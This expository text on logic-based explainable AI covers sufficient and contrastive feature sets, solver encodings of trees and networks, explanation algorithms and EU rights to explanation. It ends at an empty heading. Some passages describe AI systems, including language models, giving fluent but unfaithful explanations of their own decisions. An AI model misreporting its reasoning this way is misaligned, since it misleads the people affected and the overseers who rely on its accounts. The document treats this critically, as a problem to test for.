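# Generating explanations of machine-learning decisions: logical methods, algorithms and systems that explain themselves

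## What it means to explain a machine's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to give people the reasons for a machine-learning model's decisions. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score borrowers, and hospitals use them to read scans. Nobody can tell why the most accurate models made a particular decision just by inspecting the program.

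An explanation can come from a separate algorithm that examines the model and computes which inputs fixed the decision. It can also come from the model itself, as when a chatbot responds to a user who asks why it gave a particular answer. Either kind of explanation can easily satisfy a reader without being true, and much of the field's technical work exists to address this problem.

### Classifiers, features and instances

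In most of what follows, a model is a function. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the usual definitions. The model has m input variables, called features. Each feature i has a domain Dᵢ, the set of values it can take, such as yes or no, a list of categories, or a range of numbers. The feature space D₁ × … × Dₘ contains every possible combination of values. A classifier is a function κ that maps each point of that space to one class from a fixed set. κ must not be constant, because then there would be nothing to explain. An instance is one full set of feature values v = (v₁, …, vₘ), and the model's prediction for it is κ(v). A ten-line decision tree and a neural network with millions of weights both fit this definition, but they differ in how much work it takes to reason about them.

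Suppose a lender's application form records four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has sufficient income (I), low debt (D), a stable job (J) and a guarantor (G). The lender approves a loan if and only if income is sufficient and either debt is low or the job is stable. The rule does not use the guarantor feature.

| | Sufficient income | Low debt | Stable job | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
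| Applicant A | yes | yes | yes | no | approved |
| Applicant B | yes | yes | no | no | approved |

Four yes-or-no features give 2⁴ = 16 possible applicants, of whom the lender approves six. That is few enough to write out the whole table and see what mattered, so we can check each method against a known right answer. Real classifiers have too many possible inputs to check a guarantee by listing them all. Even thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion possible applicants.

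### Formulas, solvers and hard problems

Logic can express claims about all those applicants without listing them. The loan rule is a formula of propositional logic, I ∧ (D ∨ J), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". An assignment makes each variable true or false, and a formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true. The loan rule is satisfiable because applicant A's values make it true. The formula I ∧ ¬I, where ¬ means "not", is unsatisfiable because no income is both sufficient and insufficient.

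One formula entails another if every assignment that makes the first true also makes the second true. I ∧ D entails the loan rule because the lender approves any applicant with sufficient income and low debt, regardless of job or guarantor. The formula I alone does not entail it, since an applicant with sufficient income can still have high debt and an unstable job.

Much of logic-based explanation relies on reducing entailment to satisfiability. A formula φ entails ψ exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable. To test whether sufficient income and low debt guarantee approval, one looks for an applicant who has both and whom the lender declines, that is, an assignment that satisfies I ∧ D ∧ ¬(I ∧ (D ∨ J)). None exists, so the guarantee holds. Income alone does not guarantee approval, because I ∧ ¬(I ∧ (D ∨ J)) is satisfied when I is true and D and J are false. Whenever a guarantee fails, the satisfying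 assignment describes a specific applicant who is a counterexample.

A solver is the program that does the searching. SAT solvers handle formulas of the kind above. SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") add arithmetic and other data types, and mixed-integer programming solvers work on linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Programmers first implemented SAT algorithms in the early 1960s. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) reports that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses (variables or negated variables joined by "or"). Given enough time, they give exact answers.

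That proviso matters because satisfiability is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For satisfiability, the evidence is a satisfying assignment, which is quick to check even though it may take very long to find. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in the class. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems that are also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and nobody has proved that none exists.

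NP-hardness describes the worst case, though people often take it to mean that every case is hard. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) objects to that reading, citing the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimization that needs exponential time on some inputs but hardly ever does in practice. The objection is fair, but we can infer little from it about any particular model. A solver's success on other industrial problems is weak evidence that it can handle a formula encoding a large neural network, and Marques-Silva himself reports "no observable improvements" in exact explanations of neural networks since the first experiments in 2019.

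### Two routes, and how each can go wrong

An algorithm separate from the classifier can take the classifier and an instance and return the features that account for the prediction. For applicant B, it might return income and debt. This result is a claim about the classifier, so anyone with access to the classifier can test it by searching for a counterexample.

An explanation produced from outside the model can still be wrong, however. Many widely used tools feed the model varied inputs, observe the outputs and summarise the pattern, with no guarantee that the summary is correct. Marques-Silva cites a case in which the same explanation fitted both an approved and a declined bank loan. Under the loan rule, this can happen if a tool explains B's approval by sufficient income alone. The same explanation fits an applicant who has sufficient income but also high debt and an unstable job, and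 the lender declines that applicant.

On the inside route, the system that makes the decision also gives the reason, which researchers call a self-explanation. Suppose applicant A applies again, this time with a guarantor, and the lender has replaced its bare rule with a system that makes the same decisions but adds a sentence explaining each one. The letter reads, "Approved, because your income is sufficient and a guarantor stands behind the loan." The guarantor had no effect on the decision, as A could work out from the first application, which succeeded without one. But the explanation would still seem plausible to A, because lenders do ask for guarantors, A has one, and the loan was approved.

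An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reports what drove the decision. The letter is plausible but unfaithful, which does practical damage because people act on the reasons they are given. A neighbour with sufficient income, high debt and an unstable job who sees A's letter may find a guarantor, and will still be refused. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a model had learned from its training data that loans requested after midnight tend to default, a faithful explanation would mention the hour, and most applicants would think it was a mistake.

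Self-explanations still have advantages: they are easy to produce, they come in ordinary language, and they could in principle include a detail from an applicant's covering letter that no list of form fields would capture. But a reader cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful or invented. Someone has to test the system, for instance by removing the guarantor and seeing whether the decision changes.

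### Where the two routes come from

The inside route is the older one. Marques-Silva dates attempts to explain the workings of AI systems back to at least the late 1970s, the period of expert systems, which applied if-then rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, built at Stanford to advise on bacterial infections, let a physician type "why" during a consultation and displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Such a trace was faithful almost by construction, because it recorded the computation. But traces were often poor explanations in other respects, because they ran long and left out the medical grounds for the rules.

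The outside route draws more on work on repairing faulty equipment. In 1987 the logician Raymond Reiter published a general theory of diagnosis. It starts from a logical description of a device, the assumption that every component works, and an observation that contradicts the two together. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that removes the contradiction when we stop assuming they work. The theory applies to classifiers with few changes, with "feature i keeps the value it has in this instance" replacing "component i works" and "the prediction is different" replacing the unexpected observation. For applicant A's original application, the four feature values together with a refusal contradict the loan rule. If we stop fixing the value for income, the contradiction disappears, because the lender would decline an applicant like A with insufficient income. It remains if we free only the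 value for debt, because the stable job still secures the loan.

Two research teams independently brought this kind of reasoning to learned classifiers. In mid-2018 Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche proposed explanations for classifiers with two classes, and computed them by first translating the whole classifier into a canonical logical form. In early 2019 Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Marques-Silva proposed a definition for classifiers in general and used solvers to compute the explanations. Marques-Silva notes that the two definitions are equivalent. He helped found the field, and his surveys are scathing about rival methods. This does not affect the theorems, but his judgements of what works in practice deserve caution.

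Language models have revived the practice of getting explanations from the system itself. When asked why it recommended refusing a loan, a language model returns a fluent paragraph that resembles MYCIN's explanations. But MYCIN printed the rules it was using, whereas a language model generates its explanation word by word, like any other text. Nothing in that procedure forces the explanation to match the computation behind the recommendation, and finding out whether it does takes experiments.

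### What the law requires

In the European Union, the question also has a legal side. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. CK asked how the agency had reached that rating. It gave her a score, told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and refused further detail as a trade secret. The Administrative Court in Vienna later saw clear signs that this account was untrue, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month.

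The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives a person in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side. A member state may not adopt a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

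The EU's AI Act adds a second right, though it has little effect for now. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas this one covers decisions based on a system's output, so it can apply when an official looks at a score and then decides. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes.

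However, the high-risk rules for such systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), have been postponed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 but did not change the wording of Article 86. A Council of the European Union working document on the draft pointed out that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the right would not apply to any system before then. Systems already on the market at that date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except those meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030. For now, a lender answering applicants can look first to the privacy regulation and CK's case.

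Neither law prescribes a method, and the Court's two demands are hard to meet together. The full formula is true but not intelligible, while a friendly sentence that people can understand may be false, as the Vienna court suspected of the account CK received. This is the practical reason for a formal criterion, an exact condition that a short explanation has to meet and that someone with access to the model can test. For example, a solver can confirm the one-line explanation "You had sufficient income and low debt, and we approve everyone who has both" or produce a declined applicant who refutes it. The Court's own suggestion needs the same exactness. Higher debt would have changed the result for applicant B but not for applicant A, whose stable job would still have secured the loan. With A's income still sufficient, the lender would have refused only if A had both higher debt and an unstable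 job.

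## Deciding what an explanation must guarantee

Applicant A might ask the lender "why did you approve me?" or "what would have made you decline?" Each answer has to meet a different exact condition, so whoever produces the explanation has to choose the question before computing anything.

### "Why?" and "why not?"

To answer "why?", pick a set X of features and hold each of them at its value in the instance v. X is a sufficient set if every input that agrees with v on those features gets the same prediction. Marques-Silva writes the condition as

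∀x: (⋀ᵢ∈X xᵢ = vᵢ) → κ(x) = κ(v)

where ∀x means "for every point x in the feature space" and the large ⋀ joins one equation for each feature in X. To answer "why not another prediction?", pick a set Y of features to release and hold all the others. Y is a contrastive set if at least one input that differs from v only inside Y gets a different prediction:

∃x: (⋀ᵢ∉Y xᵢ = vᵢ) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

where ∃x means "there is a point x".

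The full set of features always meets both conditions, so it is uninformative. Adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, and the same holds for contrastive sets. The informative sets are therefore the minimal ones, which no longer meet their condition if we remove any feature. A minimal sufficient set is an abductive explanation, and a minimal contrastive set is a contrastive explanation.

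Applicant A's four features form 16 possible sets. Under the loan rule, a sufficient set must include income and at least one of debt and the job. Six sets qualify, and two of them are minimal: {income, low debt} and {income, stable job}. Releasing income can change the decision, and so can releasing debt and the job together. Ten sets include at least one of these, and the minimal ones are {income} and {low debt, stable job}.

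An explanation can be minimal in this sense and still be larger than another. {low debt, stable job} is subset-minimal because A would still get the loan if only one of the two changed, but {income} is smaller. An explainer that reports only the smallest contrastive explanation would include income and leave out the debt and the job.

### Each list determines the other

Each of A's contrastive explanations shares a member with every abductive explanation. {income} shares income with both, and {low debt, stable job} shares low debt with one and stable job with the other. A set that has at least one member in common with every set in a family is a hitting set of that family. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the abductive explanations of any instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations,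 and vice versa. They derived this from Reiter's theory of diagnosis, but there is also a short direct proof.

1. The second formula is the negation of the first when X contains exactly the features outside Y. So X is sufficient if and only if the features outside X do not form a contrastive set. (For A, the six sufficient sets and the ten contrastive ones make up the 16.)
2. Contrastive sets survive additions, so the features outside X form a contrastive set if and only if they include a whole contrastive explanation.
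3. Hence X is sufficient if and only if no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside it, which means that X hits every one of them. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets. Exchanging the two roles gives the other half.

The complete list of answers to one question is therefore enough to work out every answer to the other without querying the classifier again.

A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation or, equivalently by duality, in at least one contrastive explanation. It is necessary if it occurs in every abductive explanation. By duality, this happens exactly when the feature forms a contrastive explanation by itself, so changing it alone can alter the prediction. For A, income is necessary, debt and the job are relevant but not necessary, and the guarantor is irrelevant. B has no stable job, so both income and debt are necessary.

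### What the other features may do

A sufficient set of features guarantees the prediction "whatever values the other features take", but people interpret "whatever" differently. The interpretation changes which sets are sufficient, even for a rule as simple as the lender's.

| What the free features may do | Explanations of A's approval |
|---|---|
| take any value | {income, low debt}, {income, stable job} |
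| take any realistic value, if everyone with high debt must have a guarantor | the same two, and {income, no guarantor} |
| take any value, with at most one change from A | {income} |
| take a fixed baseline value: insufficient income, low debt, unstable job, no guarantor | {income} |
| follow a random draw, yes or no with equal chance, keeping the approval at least 70% of the time | {income} |

Letting the free features take any value gives the strongest guarantee and requires no assumptions about who applies. But it also covers inputs that never occur, such as images of random noise, and having to hold for those can make explanations longer than necessary. Staying near the instance avoids most such inputs and makes the problem easier for a solver, so work on neural networks relies on it. But A's short explanation then fails for an applicant two changes away who has sufficient income, high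 debt and an unstable job.

A fixed baseline needs the least computation, since testing a set takes one run of the classifier. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline applicant had high debt, income would no longer be enough and the two original explanations would return. A random draw allows rare exceptions and can reflect the people who actually apply, but in this example it also allows an explanation that is wrong for one covered applicant in four.

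Restricting the guarantee to realistic inputs, which seems the obvious compromise, can produce misleading explanations, as the table shows. Suppose the lender starts requiring a guarantor from everyone with high debt. Then every applicant without a guarantor has low debt, so "sufficient income and no guarantor" guarantees approval. The statement is true, but it presents the lack of a guarantor as a point in A's favour when it is only a sign of low debt.

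*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, the ordinary definition yields {woman} and {pregnant} as separate explanations. The second is redundant, because everyone it covers is a woman and so is already covered by the first, but the definition does not account for this dependency. Excluding pregnant men from the inputs does not help, because both explanations still satisfy the definition.

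The number of such extras can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a classifier looks only at feature n, in a population where feature n is 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the other n − 1 features are 1. For an instance where every feature is 1, the sensible explanation is feature n. But any group of ⌊n/2⌋ other features that are all 1 also forces feature n to be 1, so it counts as an explanation too. With 21 features, there are 184,756 such groups.

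Cooper and Amgoud therefore compare explanations by coverage, the set of realistic inputs that an explanation applies to. They discard an explanation if another sufficient set covers everything it covers and more. Under the lender's new policy, {income, no guarantor} covers two possible applicants and {income, low debt} covers those two and two others, so the first is discarded. The set {income, stable job} is kept because it covers someone with high debt. Comparing coverage makes explanations harder to check. Checking that a set is sufficient means searching for one counterexample, but checking that no other sufficient set covers more means showing, for every alternative set, that some input rules it out. This problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a complexity class that theorists believe lies above NP. The method also requires the constraints on realistic inputs to be known.

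### Contrastive explanations and nearest counterfactuals

Many tools handle "why not?" questions by returning a nearest counterfactual, which is the closest input, by some measure of distance, that gets a different prediction. This can differ from a contrastive explanation, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features, whereas a counterfactual gives new values for them, and which counterfactual is nearest depends on the distance measure. If every change to A's form counts as 1, the nearest declined applicant is A with insufficient income. If a change of income counts as 3, it is A with high debt and an unstable job. The list of contrastive explanations includes both sets of features whatever the measure. With numerical features, a nearest counterfactual may change five features slightly when a larger change to one of them would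 have been enough, in which case the features it changes are not a minimal set.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, also found a weakness in contrastive explanations. They describe a classifier that picks an outing from the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and a friend's favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing). On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. {activity} is a contrastive explanation because the classifier would pick the mountain if the friend liked skiing, but it would still pick the cinema if the friend liked climbing. This problem never arises with yes-or-no features, because each value can change in only one way. When features have more values, the set alone guarantees only that some change to those features would alter the decision, and Amgoud and Cooper call such reasons "of no use to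 a human user". That is too harsh, since a solver that confirms the existential formula also produces an input that makes it true, and the explainer can report the new value along with the feature.

The stricter alternative is a part of the instance such that every way of changing it alters the decision, but some instances have no such part. For example, on the freezing day, the friend who likes reading gets the cinema again if the temperature turns mild, or if it turns mild and the friend takes up skiing. Amgoud and Cooper proved that no counterfactual explainer can always give an answer, build it from the instance's own values, and guarantee that any change to those values alters the decision. This is one of seven combinations of properties they proved impossible. They also distinguish five types of counterfactual and show that nearly all existing tools produce the most permissive type,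 new values that change the decision for this instance and perhaps for no other.

### The dispute over the word "abductive"

In logic, abduction means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. An abduction problem consists of a background theory, a list of hypotheses and an observation. A solution is a set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. For a classifier, the theory is a logical encoding of the model, each hypothesis has the form "feature i has the value vᵢ", and the observation is the prediction. As Marques-Silva points out, any set of these hypotheses is consistent with the theory, because the instance satisfies all of them at once. A set is therefore a solution if it entails the prediction together with the theory, which is the definition of a sufficient set.

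Marques-Silva spelled this out in reply to Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, had called the term "misused" because abduction in general is not restricted to single sample points. Marques-Silva is right about the definition, since abduction allows any list of hypotheses, including one instance's feature values.

But the complaint matters in practice when features are continuous. An explanation such as "an income of €2,417 and a debt of €310 guarantee approval" covers almost nobody, because fixing even one continuous feature leaves a slice of the input space with no volume. Labbaf and colleagues instead propose "space explanations", formulas that guarantee a class and may relate features to each other, such as a patient's age to their cholesterol. They extract these formulas from a solver's proof that the prediction cannot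 change. On a small network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 inputs, abductive explanations freed 38% of the features on average and took 13 solver calls, while space explanations loosened the constraints on every feature with a single call.

However, the resulting formulas averaged 51 inequalities, while an abductive explanation had about eight conditions. Exhaustive trimming reduced one version to fewer than four inequalities, but it took about 17 seconds per patient instead of 0.04 and ran out of time on two larger networks. A less drastic option is to keep the abductive definition but replace exact values with ranges, such as an income of at least €2,000. Marques-Silva lists several algorithms that do this.

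### Explainers that see only a sample

Another way to choose a definition is to write down the properties that any explainer should have and work out which explainers have them. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, did this for explanations of a whole class, as in "why does the lender approve people?" Four of their ten properties are enough to single out one explainer:

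- Feasibility: every reason fits at least one member of the class.
- Representativity: every member of the class fits at least one reason.
- Irreducibility: no reason contains anything superfluous.
- Coherence: no possible input fits reasons for two different classes.

The only explainer that has all four properties returns every minimal sufficient reason for the class. For the loan rule, the reasons for approval are "sufficient income and low debt" and "sufficient income and a stable job". The reasons for refusal are "insufficient income" and "high debt and an unstable job". Each reason for approval contradicts each reason for refusal, as Coherence requires.

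This result assumes that the explainer can reason about every possible input. Often it cannot, because the model is secret or too large, and all it has is a sample of inputs with the model's predictions. A set then counts as sufficient if no input in the sample contradicts it. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, worked out what is possible in this setting. Checking a set is fast, taking time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of features, whatever the model. But the properties start to conflict. Suppose an explainer has seen only these four decisions:

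| Applicant | Sufficient income | Low debt | Stable job | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | no | yes | no | approved |
| Q | yes | no | no | no | declined |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | approved |
| R | no | yes | no | no | declined |

P and Q differ only in the job, so any explanation of P's approval has to mention the job. Nobody with a stable job was refused in this sample, so the job alone is enough, and the only irreducible explanation is {stable job}. Similarly, B and R differ only in income, and the only irreducible explanation of R's refusal is {insufficient income}. Both explanations fit someone with a stable job and insufficient income, but they imply opposite decisions.

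No explainer that works from samples can always give an answer, use only the instance's own values, leave out everything superfluous and remain coherent. This is one of five minimal conflicts that Amgoud and colleagues identified, and an explainer must give up at least one of the four properties to avoid it. Some earlier explainers stay coherent by sometimes returning no explanation. Their "irrefutable" explainer always answers, and keeps only explanations that conflict with no other sample-based explanation. On a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each, it needed 14 features to explain why an antelope is a mammal. {gives milk} would be enough within the sample, but it conflicts with {has feathers} as an explanation of why a crow is a bird, because an animal could in principle have both features.

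They also consider fitting a decision tree that agrees with the model on the whole sample and then explaining the tree. A tree for the zoo data splits first on milk, which separates the mammals from the rest, so the explanation for the antelope is short and coherence still holds. But many trees agree with the same sample, and the explanation is guaranteed to be true only of the particular tree that was fitted.

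These conflicts come from missing information, since minimal explanations over the whole feature space always exist and never contradict one another. The conflicts matter in practice because two of the best-known tools, LIME and Anchors, explain a model from inputs they generate and feed to it. Amgoud and Ben-Naim treat both as sample-based explainers and conclude that both violate Coherence and can therefore give incorrect explanations.

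### What a correct explanation leaves out

Even an abductive explanation over the whole feature space guarantees only the predicted class. Many models also produce a score, which can vary widely among the inputs that one explanation covers. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, study this variation in boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The sign of the total S decides the class, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts S into a probability for the positive class.

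Suppose the lender used such a model and it made the same decisions as before. A scores 3, or 95% confidence in approval. Applicants with sufficient income but only one of the other two advantages, such as B, score 0.2, or 55%. The explanation {income, low debt} covers both A and B, so A might read it as a solid reason even though it also fits people whom the model approves with only 55% confidence.

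Chagas and colleagues measure an explanation by the model's lowest confidence on any instance it covers, here 0.2. Their confidence-aware explanations are minimal sets that keep this lowest confidence beyond a threshold chosen by the user. With a threshold of 2, A's explanation becomes {income, low debt, stable job}. With a threshold of 0, it is an ordinary abductive explanation. The threshold cannot exceed 3 because every explanation of A's approval covers A. In their experiments, ordinary explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the instance being explained, and raising the guarantee made explanations only modestly longer. The confidence is still the model's own estimate, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

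## Computing one explanation with a logic solver

Abductive and contrastive explanations both depend on testing whether the prediction can change while certain features keep their values. A solver can run this test on any model that can be written as constraints.

1. Write the model as constraints that link the features to the output.
2. Add the constraint that the output differs from the prediction.
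3. Fix the chosen features at their values in the instance.
4. Run the solver. Any solution it finds is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the chosen features form a sufficient set.

Only step 3 changes from one candidate set to the next, so an explainer can load the model once and reuse it. The same test can also check explanations from any source. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied it to boosted trees and found that, on most datasets and for the vast majority of instances, the explanations from heuristic tools did not hold over the whole feature space.

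### Turning a model into constraints

A decision tree needs one constraint per path. Suppose the lender's tree tests income, then debt, then the job, and stops as soon as the decision is settled. Writing *a* for "approved", its four paths are:

- ¬I → ¬a
- I ∧ D → a
- I ∧ ¬D ∧ J → a
- I ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬J → ¬a

To test {income, low debt} for applicant A, the explainer adds I, D and ¬a. The second path makes *a* true, which contradicts ¬a, so there is no counterexample.

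Real trees also split on numbers, for example at an income of €2,000. The formula does not need the exact income, because a tree treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike. If the only thresholds are €1,500 and €2,000, the formula needs just two yes-or-no variables, p for "below €1,500" and q for "below €2,000". The explainer must also add p → q, or the solver could return an applicant who earns less than €1,500 but not less than €2,000.

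A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. Three small trees reproduce the loan rule if the first approves anyone with sufficient income, the second requires sufficient income and low debt, and the third requires sufficient income and a stable job. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ stand for their votes to approve, the encoding is t₁ ↔ I, t₂ ↔ (I ∧ D) and t₃ ↔ (I ∧ J), and a refusal means t₁ + t₂ + t₃ ≤ 1. Sufficient income and low debt already give two votes, so again no counterexample exists. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows how to write the vote count in pure propositional logic, so that an ordinary SAT solver can check for counterexamples. Earlier encodings of boosted trees and neural networks needed solvers that handle arithmetic.

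Boosted trees add up numerical scores instead of votes. Chagas and colleagues give each tree a real-valued output variable and use an SMT solver to handle the sum. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies a set of mandatory constraints while maximizing a weighted total. Here the total is a rival class's score minus the predicted class's score. If its maximum is negative for every rival, no rival can win, so the fixed features are sufficient.

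One example is a model with six trees that classifies irises into three species. It gives a flower with petals 1.4 cm long a score of 0.72284 for setosa. If the petal length is fixed and the other features vary, that score does not change, while versicolor's score can reach at most 0.64125 and virginica's stays at −0.41645. Petal length alone therefore guarantees the prediction. The solver often does not need the exact maximum, since it can stop as soon as the sign of the difference between the scores is certain.

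A neural network consists of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a simple function. The ReLU function returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A single ReLU unit can represent the loan rule:

y = max(0, 2I + D + J − 2), with approval when y > 0.

The difficulty for a solver is the max. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used an encoding that splits the sum into a positive part y and a negative part s, and adds a switch z:

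2I + D + J − 2 = y − s
y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, z ∈ {0, 1}
z = 1 → y ≤ 0
z = 0 → s ≤ 0

The switch forces one of the two parts to be zero. With I = D = 1, the left side of the equation is at least 1. A refusal requires y = 0, so s would have to be −1 or less, which the constraints forbid. So {income, low debt} is sufficient in this encoding too.

In a full network, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The encoding can omit a final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, because it does not change which score is largest. Each ReLU unit adds a switch, and n switches have 2ⁿ possible settings. A solver can rule out many settings without trying each one, but in large networks too many usually remain to check.

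### Removing features one at a time

To get from the test to an abductive explanation, start with all the features fixed, which is always sufficient. Then go through them in some order and try releasing each one. If the remaining features are still sufficient, leave it out for good; otherwise, put it back. This is the deletion algorithm. For applicant A, with the order income, debt, job, guarantor, it runs as follows:

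| Feature released | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | debt, job, guarantor | A with insufficient income | keep income |
| debt | income, job, guarantor | none | drop debt |
| job | income, guarantor | A with high debt and an unstable job | keep job |
| guarantor | income, job | none | drop guarantor |

The result is {income, stable job}. If the algorithm tests the job before the debt, it drops the job, then has to keep the debt, and returns {income, low debt}. Both are correct abductive explanations, and which one A sees depends only on the order of the tests.

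The result is sufficient because the algorithm never drops a feature unless the rest are still enough. It is less obvious why one pass is enough to make it minimal. After all, the algorithm tested income when three other features were fixed, and two of those later went. The reason is monotonicity: since additions never spoil a sufficient set, removals never rescue an insufficient one. Debt, job and guarantor together could not guarantee A's approval without income, so the job alone cannot either. The algorithm never has to test a feature twice, and an instance with m features takes m solver calls. (Probabilistic sufficient sets are not monotonic, so this argument does not carry over to them.)

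The reverse procedure finds a contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free and tries fixing each in turn, keeping it fixed only if some counterexample remains. For A, in the original order, it fixes income, leaves debt and the job free, and fixes the guarantor. The features left free form the explanation, {low debt, stable job}.

### Unsatisfiable cores and faster searches

Programmers had good algorithms for this kind of task long before anyone applied them to classifiers. When a large set of constraints has no solution, an engineer wants to know which few of them conflict. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, but can be if any one of them is removed.

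To compute an explanation, the solver is given hard constraints, which must stay, and soft constraints, which can be dropped. The hard constraints encode the model and require a prediction different from the one it gave. The soft constraints fix each feature at its value in the instance. Together they have no solution, because the model gives the instance only one prediction. A minimal set of soft constraints that still has no solution when combined with the hard ones is exactly an abductive explanation. A minimal set of soft constraints whose removal restores a solution is a contrastive explanation. Explainers can therefore use existing algorithms for extracting such sets, as Marques-Silva points out.

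When a solver finds no solution, it can also report a core, the constraints its proof used. If every feature of A is fixed and the proof used only income and the job, the explainer can drop debt and the guarantor together. The core may not be minimal, so the deletion algorithm still has to check the remaining features.

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, removes features in blocks. It splits the features into halves and tests whether one half is enough. If so, it removes the other half after a single call. If not, it searches within each half while keeping features from the other. Finding an explanation with k of m features takes at most about 2k·log₂(m/k) + 2k calls. For an image of 784 pixels and an explanation of five, the bound is about 83 calls, compared with 784 for simple deletion. But if the explanation needs 500 pixels, the bound is above 1,600, and simple deletion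 is the safer choice. Izza and colleagues claim only that QuickXplain and a related method, Progression, may reduce the number of calls in some cases.

None of these methods guarantees a smallest explanation. To find one, an explainer can repeatedly propose the smallest set of features that rules out every counterexample found so far, and use the solver to test it. For A, it would begin with the empty set, and the solver might return A with insufficient income. Any explanation must then include sufficient income, so that is the next proposal. The solver returns an applicant with high debt and an unstable job, so the explanation must also include low debt or a stable job. The third proposal is, say, {sufficient income, low debt}, and the solver finds no counterexample. This example took three solver calls, but the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of features.

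### Compiling the model instead

In 2018, Shih, Choi and Darwiche translated Bayesian network classifiers (graphs of variables linked by probabilities) into a canonical form called an ordered binary decision diagram. Like a decision tree, the diagram tests features in a fixed order, but it merges branches that lead to identical outcomes. Researchers call this kind of translation knowledge compilation, and it is meant to make later questions about the classifier easy to answer.

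For the loan rule, a diagram that tests income, debt and the job has three test nodes. To check {income, low debt}, a program follows every branch that those values leave open and sees whether any reaches a refusal. This takes time proportional to the size of the diagram and requires no solver.

Most of the computation goes into building the diagram, which can be exponentially larger than the original model. Compilation makes sense when the diagram stays small and a lender expects thousands of questions about the same model. A solver must compute each answer separately, but it can explain a decision of a model that is infeasible to compile. Marques-Silva considers compilation a serious obstacle for complex models, but research on it continues, as in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026).

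Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two routes on the voting records of US congressmen, using one politician's 16 votes. The smallest explanations from the compiled Bayesian network contained nine votes, while their own explanations of four neural networks contained three to five. Because the two methods explained different models, this result is not an advantage of their approach, although they presented it as one and called it "impressive". On the same classifier, no subset-minimal explanation can be smaller than the smallest one, whichever method finds it.

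### From small networks to large forests

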